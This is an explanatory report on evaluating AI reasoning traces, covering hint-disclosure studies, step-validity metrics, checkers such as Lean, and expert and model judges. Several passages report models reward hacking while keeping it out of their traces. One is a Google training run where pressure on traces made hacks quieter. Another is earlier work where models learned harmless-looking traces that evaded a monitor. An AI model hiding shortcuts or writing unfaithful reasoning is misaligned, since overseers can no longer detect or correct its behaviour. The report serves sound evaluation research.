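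Chua and Evans, whose results Barez and colleagues also report, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training. That training appears to make disclosure more common. But in another study R1 mentioned them only 39% of the time. The disclosure rate depends on the hints and the scoring method as well as the model, so it means little unless all three are reported.

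Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small open models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, the answer hidden in a metadata tag, and black squares marking an option. In every combination, at least 80% of the switched answers came with no mention of the hint, and for the tags and squares nearly all did. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, mentioned the hint somewhat more often, with the undisclosed share as low as 65% on one dataset. None of these models is close to the late-2026 frontier, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a leading model would disclose a hint.

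The measurements also depend on the judge's accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the traces mentioned the hint and the judge would have reported about 14%. The overall rate would be nearly right because the false positives and missed mentions almost cancel, but most of the judge's positive labels are wrong. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their later analyses using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held.

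### A training run that made shortcuts quieter

A developer can also change how much a model discloses, even by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the reasoning traces. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

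*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's results on reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Over the run, hacking-related words in the traces became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks with no mention in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

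Counting only the words would have made it look as if the model was hacking less. For a rough calculation, suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The silent ones would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, much of the 61% drop came from traces that still disclosed the hack but used fewer of the telltale words.

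In a similar Google run where the training process could not see the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the traces probably caused the change in the other run. This is still one small run, and the result depends on how Google identified hacks. But it fits earlier work by Baker and colleagues, summarized by Barez and colleagues, in which the reward included the verdict of a monitor that read the traces. Models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing the behavior the monitor was meant to catch.

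An evaluator who reports that traces seldom mention shortcuts should therefore find out whether the developer rewarded or penalized the content of those traces. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google avoids such penalties.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave hints out of their traces, but deny that this makes the traces unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components working at once, while a trace is a single sequence of text, so it has to omit some influences. On this view, a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete and still reflect how the model reached its answer.

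Part of their evidence is a measure they call faithful@k, adapted from pass@k. They drew 128 samples per question and kept the n that switched to the hinted answer, c of which mentioned the hint. Faithful@k is the chance that at least one of k traces drawn from those n mentions the hint, which equals 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint, one small model came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the tags and squares, the small models' scores hardly rose as k increased.

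A high value at k = 16 offers limited reassurance because a reader usually has one trace, not sixteen. If the samples were independent, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the contrast between rising and flat curves separates incomplete traces from truly unfaithful ones. But a hint that turns up in one trace in a thousand would also give a nearly flat curve, reaching 0.016 at k = 16. The curves could reflect only how often models mention each kind of hint.

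Their other evidence is stronger. They gave a model the question without the hint, together with a trace it had written when the hint was present. These traces did not mention the hint. If the trace had no effect on the answer, the probability of the hinted answer should have stayed where the model's normal trace put it. With the professor hint, the probability rose for all three small models on all three datasets, so the hint had worked partly through the argument in the trace. Someone reading that trace would see an argument that affected the answer, but would not learn that a professor's supposed opinion had influenced the argument.

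Barez and colleagues grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They also agree that a trace need not report every internal computation, as long as it includes the critical causes. The remaining dispute is over whether an omitted hint is a critical cause or a detail lost in compression. Barez and colleagues have the better argument, because the test keeps only questions on which adding the hint changed the answer. That selection also limits what the test can show. A trace that omits the hint may still report the arithmetic accurately, and a low disclosure rate for planted hints is not an estimate of how much of an ordinary trace is false.

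Kambhampati and colleagues reject the debate's underlying assumption that a trace is a report of anything. Developers typically reward a model only for correct final answers, so training does not specifically reward traces that describe the model's computation. DeepSeek's researchers treated it as significant when their R1 model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the next forward pass differs from the previous one only by that extra token, so the word does not indicate a sudden insight.

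They also trained transformers on mazes paired with the search records of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. Some models learned from records swapped in from other mazes. Accuracy was high when the records were all correct or all swapped, and dipped only when correct and swapped records were mixed. They suggest that a trace works as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it.

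The maze experiment shows that a trace can help without being meaningful. But it used transformers trained for a single formal task, so it doesn't show that the traces of large models carry no information. Google's run is evidence that they can carry information, because 88.8% of the hacks had some mention in the trace before the penalty had taken effect. Text unconnected to the model's behavior would not have matched it so often. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may be interpretable, but they consider this accidental and warn users not to rely on it. The Google result supports the warning, since training weakened the match within a single run.

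An evaluator has good reason to investigate when a trace describes a shortcut. The absence of such a description is only weak evidence that the model took no shortcut, and it is weaker still if the developer trained on traces.

### Summaries in place of traces

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" of the model's chain of thought, which two human experts had produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it.

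According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Kambhampati and colleagues note that the companies cite proprietary concerns and still charge customers for the hidden tokens. DeepSeek-R1, however, shows its full trace. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download and run, write into separate channels for analysis, commentary and the final answer, and the analysis channel seems to correspond to the raw trace. Outside researchers can therefore study raw traces, but mostly from models that get less news coverage.

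The value of a summary depends on the claim it is meant to support. A mathematician can check the proof in the unit distance summary regardless of who wrote it down. The summary is much weaker evidence of how the model found the proof, because it reached readers through two people and a second model. Editors tend to cut false starts and abandoned approaches, which readers would need to see how the model searched.

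Disclosure tests also become hard to interpret. Suppose that a model mentions a hint in 40% of its raw traces and the summarizer keeps half of those mentions. An outside evaluator would measure 20% and couldn't tell how many of the omissions came from the model and how many from the summarizer. Evaluators also can't infer the length of a trace from the length of its summary, though they can use the number of tokens billed if they trust that figure. Summarizing affects the evidence about tool calls least, because an evaluator who runs the tools has an independent log of the calls.

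A report that contains only summaries does not show the traces, so it is best treated as Level 0 evidence with an explanation attached, on the scale proposed by Nwadike and colleagues. A developer can provide more evidence without publishing raw traces by testing them internally and releasing the results, as Google did with its training run. Outsiders then have to accept which traces the developer chose and how it classified them, unless it also lets an independent evaluator read the originals.

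## Measuring whether the steps are valid

An evaluator who has the original traces can check them and report how often the steps are right, as Level 2 requires. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. To measure validity, the evaluator divides each trace into steps, defines what counts as an error, checks every step (with a program, a person or another model), combines the results into a rate, and compares the results with the answers. Careful evaluators can get very different rates from the same traces, often because they divide the traces differently or disagree about what counts as an error.

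### Dividing a trace into steps

Most traces are continuous prose with no agreed boundaries between steps. *TRACES* (2026), a paper about stopping models once they have reasoned enough, notes that researchers have not agreed on what a reasoning step is and lists four ways to divide a trace. An evaluator can split the text into sentences or even tokens, split it at paragraph breaks, have the model insert a marker between steps as it writes, or ask a model to divide the text into steps.

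Sentences are often too small to treat as steps, since one mathematical step may take several. Paragraph breaks are easy for a program to find, but models use them differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied the same rule to four models, splitting at blank lines and allowing at most eight steps per trace. This rule excluded 0.2% of the steps from a Qwen model, which inserts blank lines, but 14.0% from a Mistral model, which does not. Differences in step scores between those two models would therefore partly reflect their formatting.

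Rules based on meaning avoid some of this. *StepWiser* (2025) instructs a model to keep a self-contained calculation in one piece and to start a new step when the purpose changes, for example from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. People can still disagree about where the purpose changes. Evaluators should choose a rule before they see any scores, use it for every model, and publish the average number of steps it produces.

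### Deciding what counts as an error

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria researchers use to judge steps into four groups. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information in the question, and valid if it contains no error of logic or calculation. It is coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs, and it has utility if it helps reach the right answer. A program that checks only arithmetic would approve "12 feet is 24% of 50 feet" in a solution to the dolphin problem, although the dolphin is 60 feet long. The report should therefore state which of these criteria the checker tested.

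Steps that come after a mistake need a rule of their own. Suppose a model solves the dolphin problem in five steps:

1. A quarter of 16 is 4, so 4 remoras leave.
2. 16 − 4 = 11 remoras remain.
3. 11 × 12 = 132 inches.
4. 132 inches is 11 feet.
5. 11 feet is 18.3% of 60 feet.

Only the second line contains a new mistake. If the evaluator judges each step by whether it follows from the line before, four of the five pass, for a score of 0.80. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) is stricter and also marks a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it. Only the first line would then pass, for a score of 0.20. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar rule for steps that adopt an earlier error as a premise. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first wrong step,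 which would leave one correct step out of two, for a score of 0.50.

All three rules are defensible. Judging steps locally is best for finding where a model went wrong, while counting inherited errors better shows how much of the trace a reader can rely on. But the choice makes a fourfold difference here, and a reader who sees only "80% of steps valid" can't tell which rule the evaluator used.

### Two ways to combine the results

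Nwadike and colleagues propose two rates. Let N be the number of traces and Tⱼ the number of steps in trace j, and let vⱼₜ be 1 if step t of that trace passes the checker and 0 if it fails. The step validity rate (SVR) is the share of steps that pass, computed for each trace and then averaged over traces:

SVR = (1/N) Σⱼ [(1/Tⱼ) Σₜ vⱼₜ]

The verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of traces in which every step passes. It multiplies the results within each trace, so one failure makes the whole product zero:

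VSR = (1/N) Σⱼ [Πₜ vⱼₜ]

Here are both rates for four traces of different lengths:

| Trace | Steps that pass | Share that pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | SVR = 0.79 | VSR = 0.50 |

Pooling all the steps would give 22 valid steps out of 26, or 0.85. Pooling gives long traces more weight, and in this example the long traces happen to be good ones. SVR weights every trace equally, so each step of trace C counts five times as much as a step of trace A. Both methods are acceptable, but if a report gives only "the share of valid steps", readers can't tell which one was used.

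The two rates are most informative together, because SVR alone does not show how errors are spread across traces. Suppose a model produces ten traces of ten steps each, and ten of the hundred steps are wrong. If each trace contains one wrong step, SVR is 0.90 and VSR is 0. If one trace contains all ten, SVR is still 0.90, but VSR is also 0.90 because the other nine traces are fully valid.

VSR also depends heavily on trace length. If each step passes independently with probability 0.9, a two-step trace has a 0.81 probability of passing, while a ten-step trace has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A model whose steps pass 97% of the time would score even lower, about 0.30, if it needed 40 steps. In practice, errors often cluster because one mistake leads to others, so the real figure may be higher than this calculation suggests. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting VSR separately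 for short and long traces.

### How the rates mislead

**Finer steps.** A trace with three correct steps and one wrong step has a step score of 0.75. If the evaluator splits each correct step into three smaller correct ones, the score rises to 0.9, although the argument is the same. VSR stays at zero. A model can also raise its step score by writing more obvious, correct steps around its mistakes.

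**Irrelevant steps.** Steps that are true but contribute nothing also raise SVR. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) tested whether models trained to score reasoning steps would reject such steps. It added duplicates, paraphrases, circular steps and irrelevant facts to solutions to grade-school problems, and broke some steps into needlessly small pieces. One large scoring model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, kept 84% of the duplicates and 90% of the irrelevant steps. ReasonEval-34B, which has a separate score for redundancy, kept only 3% of the irrelevant steps but 78% of the duplicates.

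Lee and Yu's own method, which looks for steps that add little to what came before, removed every duplicate. It also flagged roughly half of the original human-written steps, nearly always for merging with a neighboring step rather than deletion. This is a reason to report relevance separately from validity, because whether a step is needed depends on the reader, unlike whether its arithmetic is correct.

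Neither SVR nor VSR accounts for steps that the model should have written but didn't. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that omitting a step can make the next one incoherent even though it is still valid, because it follows from the question and the earlier steps. A trace containing only the true step "the remoras add up to 20% of the dolphin's length" scores 1 on both measures. A trace with no steps has an undefined SVR, because the formula divides by zero, but its VSR is 1 by the usual convention that a product of no factors equals 1. A developer could therefore raise VSR by training a model to write fewer steps.

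Graders can fix this by listing in advance what a solution has to establish and counting anything missing as a failure. For the dolphin problem, the list might contain the number of remaining remoras, their combined length and the conversion to a common unit. This works best where most solutions use the same intermediate results, because a fixed list would unfairly penalize an unusual but complete proof.

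A model's steps can lead correctly to 20%, and the model can still answer 25%. Nwadike and colleagues' definition of validity excludes this mismatch, but the formulas detect it only if the evaluator also checks that the stated answer is the one the trace reached.

**Repaired mistakes.** If the model in the five-step example had written "11 remain, no, 12" and continued correctly to 20%, VSR would still count the trace as a failure because it contains a false statement, just as if the model had never corrected the mistake. Models trained to reason at length often try an approach, abandon it and start again, so a strict VSR can penalize the habit that makes them reliable. *Beyond the First Error* accepts a step that corrects an earlier mistake, but the mistake itself still fails, so the product is still zero.

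### Counting load-bearing errors

Counting load-bearing errors separately treats corrected mistakes more fairly. An error is load-bearing if the trace would no longer support its conclusion without the false step. Suppose the model corrected the failed step in trace B in the next line, while trace D's conclusion depends on two of its three failed steps. Three of the four traces then have no load-bearing error, which gives a rate of 0.75 to report beside the VSR of 0.50.

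The difference can be large in real traces. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps of a trace serve as premises for later ones, and found that about 89% of erroneous steps weren't used to derive the final answer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models look for defects in traces that nemotron-3-super wrote for the 2026 AIME. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was right, 0.17 of which it considered fatal, and 4.86 when the answer was wrong, 2.31 of which it considered fatal. Traces with wrong answers therefore had about 14 times as many fatal defects as those with right answers, but only about 5 times as many defects overall. Similarly, the physics study *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a load-bearing error in only two of the 24 right answers that had an error in the trace.

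This count takes more judgment than the other two because it requires tracing which steps the conclusion rests on. *ReasoningFlow* used two models for this. Their results were close for the share of errors that the conclusion did not rest on, at 89.3% and 89.7%, but differed for the remaining errors. One model classified 7.0% of all errors as feeding into a wrong answer, and the other classified 1.1% that way.

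### Right answers with invalid traces

Once the steps are scored, the evaluator can sort the traces into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the trace is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) did this with unusual precision by using iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems and records which quantities depend on which.

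One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each marsh has three more manatees than that, so 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, also 21. The problem also gives an irrelevant number of walruses in an estuary. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers start again from 0 after 22. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and each marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14.

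Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity, so it is clear where each step begins. A program checks that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. A step that used the number of manatees per marsh in place of the number of salivary glands would fail the second check, even though both are 21.

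Puduppully and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their main model saw only valid traces with no unnecessary steps, for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several levels, including levels harder than any in training:

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
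|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid trace | 4,027 | 3,154 | 1,626 |
| Right answer, invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Wrong answer, valid trace | 20 | 132 | 109 |
| Wrong answer, invalid trace | 29 | 554 | 1,611 |
| Share of right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

The first column is a good reason to publish the whole table. At 15 operations, accuracy and VSR are both 98.8%, but on 40 problems either the answer is right and the trace is invalid, or the answer is wrong and the trace is valid. At 23 operations, 58.0% of answers are right and 42.4% of traces are valid.

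The valid traces with wrong answers show a gap in the checker, which tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. One trace passed even though it multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. All 20 cases at 15 operations had this kind of fault. Some traces in the first row may also have it without it changing the answer, in which case the reported validity is slightly too high.

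Of the 750 right answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 366 had faults that were visible in the trace itself, usually because the program could not parse it. The other 384 passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only on comparison with the problem. A checker that merely recalculated the sums would have accepted them. In 377 of these, a step used the wrong quantity, and the answer survived for one of four reasons:

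- In 234 traces, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step produced the same result anyway.
- In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value reached the final calculation, but the answer still matched.
- In 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

Most of these answers were thus right by coincidence, not because the model noticed and repaired a slip. Such coincidences are unusually common in this setting because there are only 23 possible values and, since zeros spread through multiplication, about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. The figure of 31.6% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary mathematics, or for frontier models, which are vastly larger. The pattern is more reliable than the figure, since the share of right answers with valid traces stayed between 68% and 71% over three training runs, one of them twice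 as long as the others. Accuracy at 23 operations varied more, from 47.3% to 58.5%. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a related result for harder mathematics from the ProcessBench benchmark, in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

The same experiments show how much training affects what a trace looks like. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model. They also gave the main model problems that looked familiar but asked about a different quantity. Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra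 steps led toward the quantity in the original question, so the model had apparently learned to calculate toward the usual target even when the problem asked for something else.

Traces can improve a model's accuracy even when its VSR is zero. Another model was trained on traces in which the first 30% of the sentences were scrambled into an unreadable block. It reproduced such blocks, so none of its traces passed, yet it answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly. A model trained to answer without any trace got 25% right. Perhaps the scrambled traces helped because their later sentences were intact.

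### What training on outcomes does to the steps

The main iGSM model learned only from valid traces, whereas developers typically reward large models only for right answers. In a 2022 study summarized by Puduppully and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues had people label errors in solutions to grade-school problems. Models rewarded for right answers were about as accurate as those rewarded for right steps, but reached more of their right answers through wrong steps.

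Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, examined this in chess, where a program can check many statements about a position. They trained two models of 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples in a fixed format. Each example listed three candidate moves and, for each move, whether it captured a piece or gave check, how play was predicted to continue, and the estimated probability of winning. The chess engine Stockfish supplied the correct values. They then trained the models further on puzzles, using one of two reward schemes. The first rewarded only the quality of the chosen move and the correct output format. The second also rewarded accurate statements in the written reasoning.

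| Model and training | Found the best move | Average win-rate error | Chose the move it rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| with outcome rewards | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| with outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| with outcome rewards | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
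| with outcome and step rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Outcome rewards more than doubled the share of best moves but increased the win-rate error by 46% in one model and 112% in the other. The models also made false statements. In one trace, the model recommended a check, claimed a forced mate in ten moves and put the chance of winning above 99.99%, but no such mate existed. Rewarding the steps as well prevented this deterioration without making the moves worse.

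The figure of 112% mixes false statements with missing ones. If a model gave no win rate for a move, Kim and colleagues recorded the maximum error of 100 percentage points. This is a sensible way to stop a model from improving its score by omission, but it makes the average hard to interpret. If the Llama model's stated win rates had stayed as accurate as before, with an average error of 34.6 points, leaving out 59% of win rates would have been enough to raise the average to 73.2. Kim and colleagues report that models trained on outcomes often omitted win rates or gave nearly the same one for every move. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, reached an average error of 100 points, which suggests that it had stopped giving win rates altogether.

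Omission may also explain part of the fall in the last column. Kim and colleagues interpret the 31.2% as meaning that nearly 70% of the model's choices contradicted its own analysis. But they calculated this rate over all positions, and a trace without win rates has no highest-rated move to agree with, so some of the apparent contradictions may be cases where the win rates were missing. The decline was also uneven. Qwen3-8B's accuracy about whether a move gave check rose from 65.1% to 93.6%, while its accuracy about captures fell from 39.9% to 21.5%. Reporting missing claims separately from false ones would show how much each contributed to the decline.

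The mathematics results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Outcome rewards raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%. The share of traces whose conclusion matched the final answer fell from 82.1% to 62.1%, so the model more often gave answers that its working did not reach. The abstract also reports a decline in arithmetic, but the share of correct calculations rose slightly in this experiment, from 63.8% to 65.8%. It fell only in a second experiment, from 66.9% to 61.8%, which used a version of the model without reasoning training.

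When Kim and colleagues also rewarded correct calculations and agreement with the answer, Qwen3-0.6B reached 90.5% for correct calculations and 88.9% for agreement, with accuracy almost unchanged at 76.3%. Because the training rewarded these two properties, the gains don't establish that the solutions became sounder in other ways. The arithmetic measure tests only whether a calculation gives the stated result, so a solution to the dolphin problem that multiplied 60 feet by 12 remoras and correctly wrote 720 would pass.

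## Choosing a checker for the steps

When a step passes, that means only that the checker found no fault of the kinds it can detect. Two reports with the same share of valid steps can therefore support different claims, depending on the checker:

| Checker | What a pass means | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or algebra program | The stated result follows from the stated calculation | The problem called for a different calculation |
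| Replayed tool call | The tool returns what the trace reports | The model made the wrong call or ignored the result |
| Software tests | The code behaves as expected on the tested inputs | Its behavior on other inputs |
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement does not match the question |
| Human expert | A qualified reader found no error | The reader missed an error or did not count it as one |
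| Trained step scorer | The steps look like steps labeled correct in training | Gaps between steps, or faulty training labels |
| Language model as judge | The model reported no error under its instructions | The model excused an error because the answer was right |

Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever they exist, as they do for the first four rows. These are the most dependable checks, but they test narrower properties than readers often assume.

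### Correct answers and complete answers

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a system for solving math problems that combined a language model with an algebra program. In one problem, the number *a* could be either 0 or 2, but the system proposed only *a* = 2. Its checker substituted 2 into the problem's condition, found that it held, and passed the incomplete answer.

The equation a² = 2a, which has the same two solutions, 0 and 2, shows what went wrong. Substituting 2 gives 4 on both sides, so 2 is a solution, but that calculation can't show that 0 is also a solution. Let P(x) mean that x satisfies the condition, and let C be the set of proposed answers. Substitution establishes correctness, which means that P(c) is true for every c in C. Someone who asks for an equation's solutions also wants completeness, which means that C contains every x for which P(x) is true.

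To test completeness, a program has to solve the equation itself and compare its solution set with the one given. It would then reject {2} because the full set is {0, 2}. Substituting more values might find the missing solution, but it can't establish that none is missing unless there are few enough possible values to try them all.

Reasoning traces can have the same gap. In the AIME problem about paired letters, a trace might count the 1,800 pairings in which G is the first letter of the last word but omit the 120 in which it is the second. Every line of the count could still pass an arithmetic check. Detecting the omission requires a checker that can determine which cases the solution must cover.

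Yin's scale grades checkers by this distinction and by the source of the standard they apply. At L0, a language model judges the result. L1 uses rules taken from the problem, and L2 uses an independent source of truth to establish correctness. L3 adds completeness for a single property, and L4 adds it for a whole domain. L5 would require completeness for everything, which is impossible. This scale is separate from Levels 0 to 2, which grade reports. A report can reach Level 2 with a language model as its judge, even though Yin would classify that judge as L0.

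It is too early to treat the scale as a standard. Yin measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Language models that independently applied the final rules agreed well with one another, at 0.77 to 0.84, but agreement between a model and Yin was only 0.43 to 0.55. Yin did not test other human raters. However, the difference between correctness and completeness is a matter of logic and does not depend on the scale.

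### Calculations, tool calls and tests

Programs that check arithmetic or algebra almost never make mistakes about what they test. Errors usually arise in converting the trace into a form the program can read. Yin's algebra checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but the full system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs. The language model alone solved all 20 each time. In the full system, the language model had to break each problem into parts for the checker, and Yin found that the quality of this breakdown largely determined the result. An evaluator who uses such a checker should report how many steps it could read and how the score treats the steps it could not.

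To replay a tool call, the evaluator runs the logged request again under the same conditions and compares the new output with the logged one. The evaluator then compares the logged output with what the trace says the tool returned, and finally checks whether the following steps use that value. If the log shows that a calculator returned 144 for 12 × 12 but the trace continues with 124, the new output matches the log and only the later checks catch the error.

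Some tool calls are hard to replay. A web search may return different pages a week later, and evaluators won't want to repeat a call that deleted a file or sent a payment. They can instead run the agent in a resettable copy of its environment, or save every output during the original run. They can then check whether the trace matches the saved outputs, though a match doesn't show that the tool was right.

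What the record documents also matters. Yin separates evidence that someone authorized an action from evidence that the action happened. A log entry showing that a user approved a payment supports the trace's statement "the user agreed". To check "the payment went through", the evaluator needs the state of the payment system afterward.

Software tests have limited coverage. Yin notes that most problems in HumanEval, a popular set of short programming exercises, have only three to five test assertions, so a faulty program can pass. Tests also often check only the final result. If a model reasons for ten pages and then submits a program, testing the program gives Level 0 evidence about that reasoning. Tests count as step checks when the steps are code, for instance when a model builds a solution from small functions and the evaluator tests each one.

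### What a proof in Lean establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every inference from the axioms to the final statement, and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. This avoids the mistakes human readers make when they are tired or accept a step because it looks familiar.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. An OpenAI model had found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version was ready a day later. The Lean version establishes that the theorem, as stated in Lean, is true. It would do so even if the model's private trace were full of abandoned approaches and false claims, because Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof.

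For the same reason, we can learn little about that trace from the Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the order of work for an earlier set of results. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The formal proof is a new document written after the search. It is excellent evidence that the model can produce a valid proof, but it doesn't show how the model came up with the idea.

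The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the question people care about. Small conventions can cause this. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, since natural numbers can't be negative. A translator who forgets this rule could state a theorem that looks right but means something else, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

OpenAI released hundreds of results on October 6, 2026, with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results and found that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

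Checking the match is much less work than checking the proofs. For OpenAI's ten earlier results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with their informal versions rather than read 249 pages. The release names each statement, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. Lean has a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile, but it shows up in the list of axioms, so readers can check for it there.

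A paper can also claim more than its Lean file covers. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with an exotic four-sphere, a space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many. An evaluator should therefore treat only the theorem in the Lean file as checked and assess the other claims separately.

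### Experts and the location of an error

Most reasoning has no formal version, so evaluators often rely on specialists to read it. In February 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems chosen by mathematicians. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Even after experts gave feedback, it says only that at least five attempts have a high chance of being correct.

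*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, by Will Yeadon and colleagues, measured how well reviewers agree about errors. The researchers selected 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that required several steps and had a definite answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces with no planted errors. Reviewers looked for the earliest step that asserted something false. Abandoned approaches and omitted derivations did not count as errors, but false statements made while exploring did.

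Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labeled and debated all 237. The two reviews agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the traces they both covered, and on whether the trace contained an error for 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% for random choices. Yeadon then settled the final labels without knowing which review had proposed each label.

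Since one of the two reviews was by AI, these figures don't measure how well physicists agree with each other. An earlier pilot measured this by having six people label 18 traces. Pairs of them agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step where the first error occurred. This makes the verified solution rate, which needs only a verdict on the whole trace, easier to measure reliably by hand than the step validity rate.

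In the final labels, 130 traces had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer and an error. Most errors in the last group were harmless. In eight traces the model repaired the error or made it in a branch that it abandoned, in seven the error was in a side remark, and in seven it was a slip that did not change the requested result. The right answer depended on the error in only two traces. One of those questions asked, in part, whether a mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but the model's reason concerns a different quantity.

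The exact proportions are uncertain because there are only 24 such traces, and Yeadon personally settled the labels for 16 of them. Even so, they are another reason to have experts separately count the errors that the conclusion depends on.

### Judges that know the answer

Language models are much cheaper than physicists, and Yeadon and colleagues tested eight of them as judges on the same 237 traces. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces a judge flags and the share of clean traces it passes. A judge that flags every trace or none scores 50%.

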